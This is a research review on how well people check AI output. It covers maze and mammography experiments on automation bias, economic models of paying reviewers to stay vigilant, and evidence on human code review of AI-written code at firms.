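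Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit from the maze, while others also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could spot the error by following it. The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If these are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times higher without the path.

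Only explanations that saved effort led people to accept fewer wrong answers. When the AI's path appeared as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent.

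These results fit the prediction that people check more when checking gets easier. But the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw, whereas a language model can write a persuasive defense of a mistake. The stakes were also low. Participants could not choose how many mazes to give the AI, so the experiments did not test whether easier checking increases delegation.

Newer experiments on checking tools often remove the choice of whether to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged AI-generated answers using supporting information. The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used that information, and replaced participants who repeatedly ignored it. This is reasonable for measuring how well people judge when they check, but it excludes people who decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes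 experiments in which people rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences, some with help from an AI fact-checker. The raters were paid by the hour, so they had little to gain by skipping a check.

Checking may also be harder on the tasks that people most want to delegate. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), respondents said they could verify the AI's output in about 86% of answers on simple problems and 68% on difficult ones. These are self-assessments, so they may be too high. If the pattern is real, a developer who starts delegating harder work will check it less reliably, even if their skill hasn't declined.

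A fact-checking experiment by the economists Agarwal and Moehring (2025) provides evidence against the rational model. Participants gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. Such people may check too much when the AI is reliable. Agarwal and Moehring conclude that the best policy is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones. The maze participants made the opposite error, accepting wrong answers they could have caught, so neither error seems universal.

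The prediction about better AI has some support. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time and effort on each résumé than recruiters with a less accurate one. Some reduction in effort is rational when the AI is more accurate, so this finding alone doesn't show that the recruiters were careless.

### The price of a vigilant supervisor

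Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying workers to stay vigilant gets more expensive for an employer as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paradox can lead a firm to delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

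Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose an employer can't see how hard a reviewer checks and pays her a reward R for each item that turns out correct. The AI errs with probability p. The reviewer chooses effort e, which catches a fraction e of the errors and costs her e²/2. Extra effort only affects her pay when the AI is wrong, so her best choice is e = Rp. Catching 80% of errors costs her 0.32 in effort however often the AI errs, but getting her to do it takes a reward of 8 per item if the AI errs 10% of the time, 80 if it errs 1% of the time, and 800 if it errs 0.1% of the time.

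Now suppose that an undetected error costs the employer 1,000 and the AI errs 1% of the time. A vigilant reviewer saves the employer 8 per item at a real cost of 0.32, so her vigilance is worth far more than it costs. But the employer would have to promise her 80 per item to make her vigilant, and so does better without vigilant review.

The 50-cent bonus in the maze study worked under much easier conditions. The AI was wrong on one maze in four, so catching every error was worth up to 12.5 cents per maze. If the AI had been wrong on one maze in a hundred, catching every error would have been worth at most half a cent per maze.

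### Which assumptions produce the paradox?

One is that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer instead fines the reviewer 80 for each escaped error, with the AI still wrong 1% of the time, she again chooses to catch 80% of errors, and her fines average 0.16 per item. A wage of 0.48 covers both the fines and her effort, so the employer's net outlay is only 0.32. This removes the paradox, but one missed error now costs her the wages from about 167 items. Few people would accept such a contract, and many employers could not legally offer it. The threat of dismissal has some of the same effect on someone with a good job to lose.

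The steep rise in cost also depends on a flat reward per correct item. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, including random spot checks and bonuses for a good overall record. But for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, their lower bound on the cost across all such rules only doubles when the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the bound for flat rewards rises a hundredfold. A well-designed bonus might therefore cost far less than a flat reward, though the proof doesn't guarantee that such a bonus exists.

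Professional pride would keep a reviewer checking as errors become rare if she takes satisfaction in careful reading itself. If she cares instead about preventing errors, she has, in effect, a larger R, and her motivation fades as errors become rare, just as it would with a cash reward.

Yin and colleagues also treat every item as equally likely to be wrong. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, and the formula shows why. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of items overall, but 90% of its errors fall in 10% of the items, and the reviewer can recognize which items those are. The error rate on those items is 9%, and the reward needed for checking them drops from 80 to about 9. The other items have an error rate of about 0.1%, and she would leave them unread. The share of items she checks falls from 100% to 10% because the employer is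 using her attention well.

Finally, the argument holds the effort of checking constant. If a tool cuts that effort to a fraction k of what it was, the necessary reward becomes ke/p. A tenfold fall in effort then exactly offsets a tenfold fall in the error rate, so easier checking remedies the paradox if it keeps pace with the AI's accuracy. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon similarly argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. That seems right for people who already delegate, but the developer's switch at an α of 0.25 is a counterexample for those still working by hand.

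### Planted errors and rewards for checking

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI answers in a small random fraction of items and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she catches. She can't tell which items those are without checking them, so she has to check the others just as carefully. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is 16, she again catches 80% of errors. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.64 per item, whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%.

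This answers the paradox while accepting its assumptions, because the worker's reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails naturally. Ordinary test questions with known answers don't have this effect, since a good AI gets nearly all of those right too.

In practice, it is hard to make planted errors convincing. Altering a correct answer is easy, but reviewers may learn to spot the alterations instead of real mistakes. Reusing the AI's past mistakes avoids this, though a very accurate AI makes few of them and its old mistakes may not resemble its new ones. The employer must also prevent planted errors from taking effect, which matters more for a software change than for a label on a picture. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated workers who follow the theory, so it is unknown whether real reviewers would respond as strongly. Anthropic used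 planted commands to measure how many dangerous actions people refused, but did not pay them for each one they caught.

An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly. When Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort to their model, more people check and fewer combinations of abilities leave the employer worse off. However, careful checking is hard to observe. Software can record how long a file stayed open or how many comments someone wrote, but a reviewer can keep a file open and write comments without reading closely.

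Such a reward offsets some of the effort of checking, so it has the same side effect as making checking easier. It draws people away from manual work, because the employer pays it only when someone delegates. For the developer with β at 0.75, her employer loses from the switch to delegation when α is between about 0.25 and 0.38 without the reward, and between about 0.20 and 0.35 with it. The reward makes delegation benefit her employer when α is 0.36, but when α is 0.22 it persuades her to give up manual work that was more accurate.

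## Do people look less carefully after a machine has checked?

People often look less carefully after a machine has checked. In several experiments, people who knew that a machine or a colleague had already checked something found fewer of the remaining faults. Some of them spent as long looking as anyone else and believed they were trying hard, so the effect isn't only due to people rationally choosing to save effort. But the faults the machine catches can outweigh the ones people then miss. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI support did far less reading and found more cancers.

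### Looking without seeing

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works, and automation bias means favoring a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and proposes a single explanation based on attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with watching the machine. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which people caught fewer of a machine's errors when they had other tasks. A developer who writes her own code while an AI reviewer works through the queue divides her attention in a similar way.

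Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at the right spot. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The paper's own experiment, in which 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards, suggests that the same thing happens in quality control. Some students worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with its findings marked in red. The marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the session, but after that five defects were left unmarked. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups spent about the same amount of time, uncovered about as much of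 each board and said they had put in a lot of effort.

People therefore caught about 66% of those defects with the robot and 85% without it, although they spent the same time per board. A manager who used time spent to judge how carefully people checked would have seen no difference.

Even so, far fewer defects got through with the robot. People working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects on the boards. People working with the robot missed fewer than two, assuming they left its correct marks in place. If they had stayed as alert as the people working alone, they would have missed fewer than one. The experimenters made up the robot's accuracy, so these numbers don't predict how well a real inspection line would do, but they show how a person can become a worse checker in a system that lets fewer errors through.

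### When someone else is checking too

People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. As a result, two people did no better than one. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs again did better than one person.

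If one person finds 70% of faults, two equally good people who work independently and don't loaf should find 91%, because each would miss 30% and both would miss only 9%. How close a pair gets to that figure seems to depend partly on what the second person can see. Cymek (2024) tested this with a task modeled on reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Neither the first nor the second inspectors eased off when the second could not see the first's marks. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first inspectors but found about as many targets, with fewer false alarms, and the pairs found more than people working alone.

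The first checker's reliability also matters. Cymek cites an experiment in which people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. An AI reviewer meets both conditions that encourage loafing if it is usually right and the human reviewer can read its comments before approving a change.

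### When faults become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues with the first experiments on this in visual cognition and notes that later studies found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in the normal workload than in the single session. In Scientific American's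 *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers suggest that rarity may account for something like half of the cancers missed in screening, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a newer experiment with 60 volunteers, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to drifting attention.

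An AI reviewer removes faults, so the developer encounters fewer of them. The prevalence effect implies that she would then catch a smaller share of those that remain, even if she read for just as long. This would compound the problem of paying for vigilance that Bastani and Cachon describe. Still, if the AI reviewer catches 80% of faults, two would escape per 100 changes even if she caught none, compared with four when she read everything herself without an AI reviewer.

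If software instead removes clean items, faults become more common among the rest. This should help the people who read the rest, but perhaps not much. In an editorial that Hall (2025) quotes in *Mammography Study*, Wolfe points out that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer. If AI cleared half of the examinations, the rate among the rest would rise to only 0.8%.

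Planting faults can keep people alert, and airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage for this reason. In the probe-trials experiments, people missed a smaller share of rare targets when known targets were added, with feedback after each. But when people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones. This limitation also applies to Yin and colleagues' scheme of planted AI errors. A reviewer who practices on planted security holes might get no better at spotting a subtle mistake in a calculation.

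### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion in front of them

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is one of the clearest demonstrations of automation bias in professionals. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A pretend AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

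| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The accuracy gap is between readings with good and bad suggestions, not between readings with and without AI, so it includes the help people got from good suggestions.

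A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), had ten readers from the UK's national breast screening program examine 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Any memory of the cases should have helped the readers the second time, so it can't explain the drop.

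The AI's false alarms did not cause the same harm. On the 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with AI and 21% without. They seem able to dismiss a wrong mark when they can examine the spot themselves, but when the AI fails to mark something, they have no marked spot to examine.

Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points a second, instead of 0.47, when they read mammograms with cancers the AI had missed. That change is small compared with the large fall in the catch rate. As with the circuit boards, people may have looked at nearly as much but taken in less. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little previous experience with AI support and that the study tested only one company's software.

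These experiments deliberately use many cases where the AI is wrong, so they measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does but not how often it would happen. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. If readers lose 32 percentage points on those, they must gain about 17 points on the other cancers to break even. If an AI missed only 10% of cancers and readers lost just as much on each, a gain of less than 4 points on the rest would be enough. Finding out whether AI support helps overall therefore requires a trial with an ordinary mix of cases.

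### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to standard screening, where two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software first scored each examination for the risk of cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

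| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly given the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that in earlier results from the trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per examination, that cut means only about one examination in eight got a second radiologist.

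Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the trial's closest measure of escaped errors. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI group as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result narrowly met that standard.

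The rise in cancers detected at screening was statistically significant, but it measures avoided errors less directly. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, while cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

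A person still examined every woman's images, though the trial reduced the number of human checks per woman. The catch rate rose, but this doesn't show that radiologists stayed alert. They may well have missed more of the cancers that the AI scored as low risk, and made up for it by catching more of the ones it flagged.

The trial also does not test whether people delegate more. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports that Sweden invites most eligible women for screening every 18 months to two years. Making mammograms easier to read therefore did not increase their number. A software team that saved 44% of its reviewing time, by contrast, could use that time to accept more work.

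### Replacing attention or redirecting it

An AI's output can help people decide where to look, or it can lead them to think they don't need to look. A second eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, found the first effect. The study's 12 radiologists read 150 breast examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI, they looked at the area around a cancer for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4 without it, and their gaze covered less of the breast as a whole. Total reading time hardly changed. Their accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

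Narrowing the search this way helps when the AI marks the right places. When it marks nothing and there is a cancer, readers give the cancer less attention than they otherwise would. The Swedish rule limits this risk because the most suspicious examinations get extra attention and at least one person still reads those with low scores.

Pesapane, a breast radiologist, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that studies of AI support get different results because the people reading beside the AI differ. That is probably part of the reason, but the mix of cases matters too. In Taib and colleagues' test, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more errors than readers would meet in an ordinary week.

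Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and laboratory research supports him. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, people rely too heavily on a machine's marks, especially when the marks are there from the start rather than added after a first decision. But doing a full reading first gives up most of the time the AI could have saved. A team that adopted this rule for code would catch a larger share of problems with its AI reviewer, but it could not review more code.

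Making the person's own check easier might reduce automation bias without that drawback. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify independently, which agrees with the maze experiments. The review adds that explanations of an AI's decision don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

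These effects are hard for the people involved to notice. The students with the robot thought they had done a good job, and the paid testers who let most of Anthropic's dangerous commands through couldn't have known it at the time. Somebody has to find the misses afterwards. The Swedish researchers could do this because a missed cancer often becomes apparent within two years. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, since a software update can change the AI's accuracy without anyone noticing. Measuring each person's results may also improve their checking, as expecting individual feedback did in Cymek's 2018 experiment.

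Radiology has gone without such measurement before. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit.

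## Has human code review kept up with AI-written code?

In the broadest dataset, which covers several hundred firms, human review has kept up on average, though approvals now take much longer. At one company where the volume of code tripled, review fell behind. Coding agents mainly reduce the effort of writing code, so firms that adopt them show what happens to checking when code becomes easier to produce.

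### Code and review at 655 firms

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They use records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The records combine work on GitHub with calendars and data from Jira, a program in which teams log tasks and bugs. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton can compare each adopter with firms that adopted later or not at all.

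That comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small pilots delay new tools much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons mostly unrelated to the firms' growth.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the results of the latest version, dated 14 November 2026, which covers 720,542 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026.

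| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira issues) | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Estimated labor spent coding | −22.7% |
| Estimated labor spent reviewing | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

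The earlier version, from August 2026 with data up to March, estimated smaller increases of 30% for lines of code and 23% for pull requests. Agents may have become more capable and more heavily used in the later months, but the set of firms also changed, from 718 to 655, so the two versions don't establish a trend.

Engineers opened 36% more pull requests with an estimated 23% less coding labor, or about 76% more per hour of coding. Some pull requests still contain handwritten code, so their number is not a direct count of delegated tasks, but delegation seems to be the only plausible explanation for such an increase.

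Review labor grew by 43.4% and the number of pull requests by 35.7%, so each pull request received about 6% more review labor. The average pull request also had about 6% more lines, so review labor per line was roughly unchanged. On these figures, people delegated more without checking less. The firms managed this by moving engineers' time from writing code to reviewing it.

Review still became a bottleneck. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer to finish once started. These figures measure elapsed time, not how much attention reviewers gave. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more labor on each pull request, total review labor would have more than doubled. Much of the delay probably came from authors having more to fix. In the August version, a larger share of code updates needed revisions after firms adopted agents.

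A firm can't easily shorten the queue by assigning whoever is free. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, so hiring can't quickly increase it. New employees need time to learn the code before they can review it competently.

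Two days before publishing this analysis, Woodruff argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without real scrutiny, but Chen and Stratton's results led Woodruff to withdraw that claim. Woodruff now attributes the gap between 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more finished tasks to reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back. That probably explains some of the gap, but engineers may also be splitting tasks into more pull requests or using agents for work that has no Jira ticket. Larger tasks are a less likely explanation, since the August version found no change in how long the average task should take to resolve.

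### What the averages can hide

Average review labor per change can stay level while a smaller share of changes gets any review. Suppose reviewers read every change before adoption, and after adoption put 30% more labor into each change they read. Even with the estimated increase in review labor, they would then read only 81% of the new volume. The long waits suggest that teams weren't merging everything unread, but a team can make important changes wait for review while it merges minor ones unread.

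The 6% rise in review labor per pull request is also a model-based estimate, and it is small enough that a modest error could turn it into a fall. If total review labor actually rose by 30% instead of 43%, each pull request got about 4% less review labor than before.

Software records comments, which seems to make them firmer evidence, but AI reviewers may account for some of the growth. The firms' adoption rate for AI review tools is 79.1%, although people still write most of the comments. If the count includes AI comments and their share rose from zero to 28%, people wrote no more comments per change than before. People also comment for reasons other than scrutiny. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects were meant to steer an agent.

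The number of bug reports stayed about the same, which is encouraging. If all the figures are per developer, bug reports per pull request fell by about 26%. But a bug is counted only if somebody notices it and files a ticket, and an engineer whose agent can fix it in minutes may not file one. Woodruff notes that tickets also measure outages poorly, because a typo and a failure that takes down a service each count as one bug. Chen and Stratton have no data on incidents, but in one of their 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required senior staff to approve such code.

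Firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably better organized than most, so the average firm may have coped less well. Firms that bought coding agents may also have bought AI reviewers around the same time, in which case part of the measured effect comes from checking taking less work. Even so, people kept doing most of the reviewing when nearly four in five firms had software that could do some of it.

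### Authors who have not read their own code

A code change used to have two human readers, its author and its reviewer. When the author submits an agent's work without reading it, only the reviewer is left, and a measure of review won't show that the author didn't read the code.

Chen and Stratton's figures allow a rough estimate of how large this change could be. If all the labor that left coding went into review, engineers spent the same total time on 35.7% more pull requests, or about 26% less on each. Part of the lost time was typing, which doesn't need to be replaced, but writing code by hand also forces a person to think about what it does.

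*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a study of reviewers at a large multinational software company. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

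One interviewee said that authors "don't look at the code they're producing" and explain odd choices by saying that the AI made them. Another tried to coach an author's agent through a series of review comments while the author only relayed messages, but the agent never got the change right. That reviewer felt that all the responsibility had moved to reviewers.

The survey asked developers who had worked before AI coding tools how often they now ran into various problems. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question.

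| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

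Descriptions of code changes have improved, but authors have become less able to explain their changes, probably because AI now writes many of the descriptions. Reviewers can no longer take a clear description as a sign that the author understood the work. One interviewee also used to review changes more lightly when a colleague had a good record, but now checks every change as closely as an intern's.

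*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when generated code comes without a rationale, evidence that it works, or a person who takes responsibility for it. This debt raises c, the time one full check takes, in the formula for the human-checked share. This may explain how reviewers can spend more labor on each change and still feel less thorough. If a full check now takes 20% longer, 6% more labor covers only about 88% of it.

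Developers have adapted partly by reading selectively. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees focused on design because they trusted AI tools to catch small defects, while others no longer had time to read line by line. Both groups' reviews count toward the human-checked share, even though the reviewers may not have read most of the code.

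About a third of the developers who answered a question on managing their attention said they now set aside more time for review, which fits Chen and Stratton's estimate that labor shifted toward review. But 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Those who used AI to review did not report less difficulty.

These opinions come from the 9% of invited developers who responded, and those frustrated with review may have been more likely to answer. Still, survey respondents were less negative than interviewees. Interviewees complained that authors repeated mistakes and handled comments badly, whereas survey respondents more often said these problems had become rarer. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads see more of the bad cases. If so, a company-wide average understates the strain on those who review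 the most.

When developers picked the two most helpful remedies from a list that left out AI review tools, they most often chose an expectation that authors review their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before submitting it. Reviewing by hand brings back a human reading before the reviewer's. An AI tool may remove many faults from an AI-written change, but the reviewer is still the first person to read the code.

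### When volume grows faster than reviewers' time

At the company that set out to double its output, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew far less. He and colleagues found that people reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests and left written comments less often when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%.

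The number of pull requests with human comments rose by about two-thirds, if these figures cover the same months as the growth in volume. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were therefore approvals that showed no sign of close reading.

The difference from Chen and Stratton's firms is probably mostly due to speed. A firm can handle 36% more pull requests by moving some engineers' hours into review, but reviewing three times as many at the same depth takes three times the hours. This company also set no limits on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound, not as typical. More firms could end up in its position if agents keep reducing the effort of writing code faster than the firms can train reviewers.

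The study also shows how a common comparison can miss a decline in checking. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. This doesn't show that reviewers became more careful, because a comparison within each month can't detect a decline over time in the scrutiny of all pull requests.

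*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) instead follows individual reviewers, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell.

The paper's explanation is that reviewers got used to agents' work and began to approve it by reflex as their workload grew. They may also have learned which kinds of change an agent handles well, in which case it was sensible to read those changes less closely. Approval rates and comment counts can't distinguish habit from learning, because either would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Planting faults in the code could distinguish them, since habit would make reviewers miss more faults in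 every kind of change, while learning would make them miss more mainly in the kinds where agents rarely make mistakes.

Reviews can become lighter and more frequent at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues found a rise in reviewing of agents' work, which also appears when they count projects. The share of projects that merged all their agent-written pull requests without any review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026.

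### From written code to released software

Much of the additional code never ends up in released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted up to three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish tasks on their own. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

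With all three generations of tools, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but only 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. These increases are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because Demirer and colleagues study people who used the tools, whereas a firm that adopts agents also employs people who rarely use them.

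To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software as a sequence of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other at all, and higher values mean that replacement is easier.

For a single stage with equal weights on both inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

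Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where Y is the stage's output, X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. All three start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by only 21%. If X grows without limit, Y never rises by more than 26%. Doubling both doubles Y. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any positive weight on human effort puts some limit on what additional code can achieve alone.

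Human effort at the later stages includes deciding what to build and preparing a release as well as review, so the limit can't all be attributed to review. Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity of 0.25 because it fits the shrinking gains, so it is not separate evidence of what caused them. Lines of code may also exaggerate the gap if AI writes longer code for the same result. The elasticity describes a period when people still reviewed most work before releasing it, and it could rise if firms let AI take over more of the later stages.

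Some of the limit lies outside software teams. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Faster review would not increase the use of apps that few people want or have discovered yet.

Slow review can still appear to hold back a firm's output considerably. Chen and Stratton simulate software output up to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off, but if review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. A five-year projection of such a fast-changing technology is a weak forecast, but it shows why managers would want to speed up review.

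Woodruff worries about how firms will speed up code review. A firm can give reviewers smaller changes, better tests and tools that help them understand code faster. It can also let software approve more changes, or set a target for how quickly teams merge. Time to approval falls either way, so managers who track only that number won't know whether anyone still understands the code being released.

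## Does the volume of work grow when checking itself gets cheaper?

The volume of work sometimes grows, but the evidence for a large increase is weak. In US trucking, cheaper monitoring led companies to give more work to drivers they had to supervise, though it is unclear whether each truck carried more. Software projects merged more changes after they automated their tests. Developers with AI reviewers submit more pull requests, but smaller ones. Hardly any of these studies measured the share of work that people check.

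### Monitoring truck drivers

Trucking companies used to know little about what a truck did between departure and arrival. A driver could take a long break, speed and still arrive on time, and the company paid for the wear on the truck. In the late 1980s, companies began to install two kinds of on-board computer. A trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, logged speed, hard braking and stops, and the driver handed in the data after the trip. An electronic vehicle management system logged the same data, showed dispatchers where the truck was and let them message the driver.

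Economists could partly separate the effect of checking from the effect of better planning because there were two devices. Trip recorders mainly make drivers easier to check and engines easier to maintain, since their data arrive too late to help a dispatcher find the truck's next load. The more advanced system does the same and also helps dispatchers plan. Almost no trucks had either device in 1987, but about a third did by 1997.

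*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) examines whether the monitoring devices changed who owned the trucks. Drivers who own their trucks have more reason than employees to drive carefully when nobody is watching. But a company that owns the truck can decide which loads it carries without bargaining with the driver. Cheaper monitoring reduces the disadvantage of using employees. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%.

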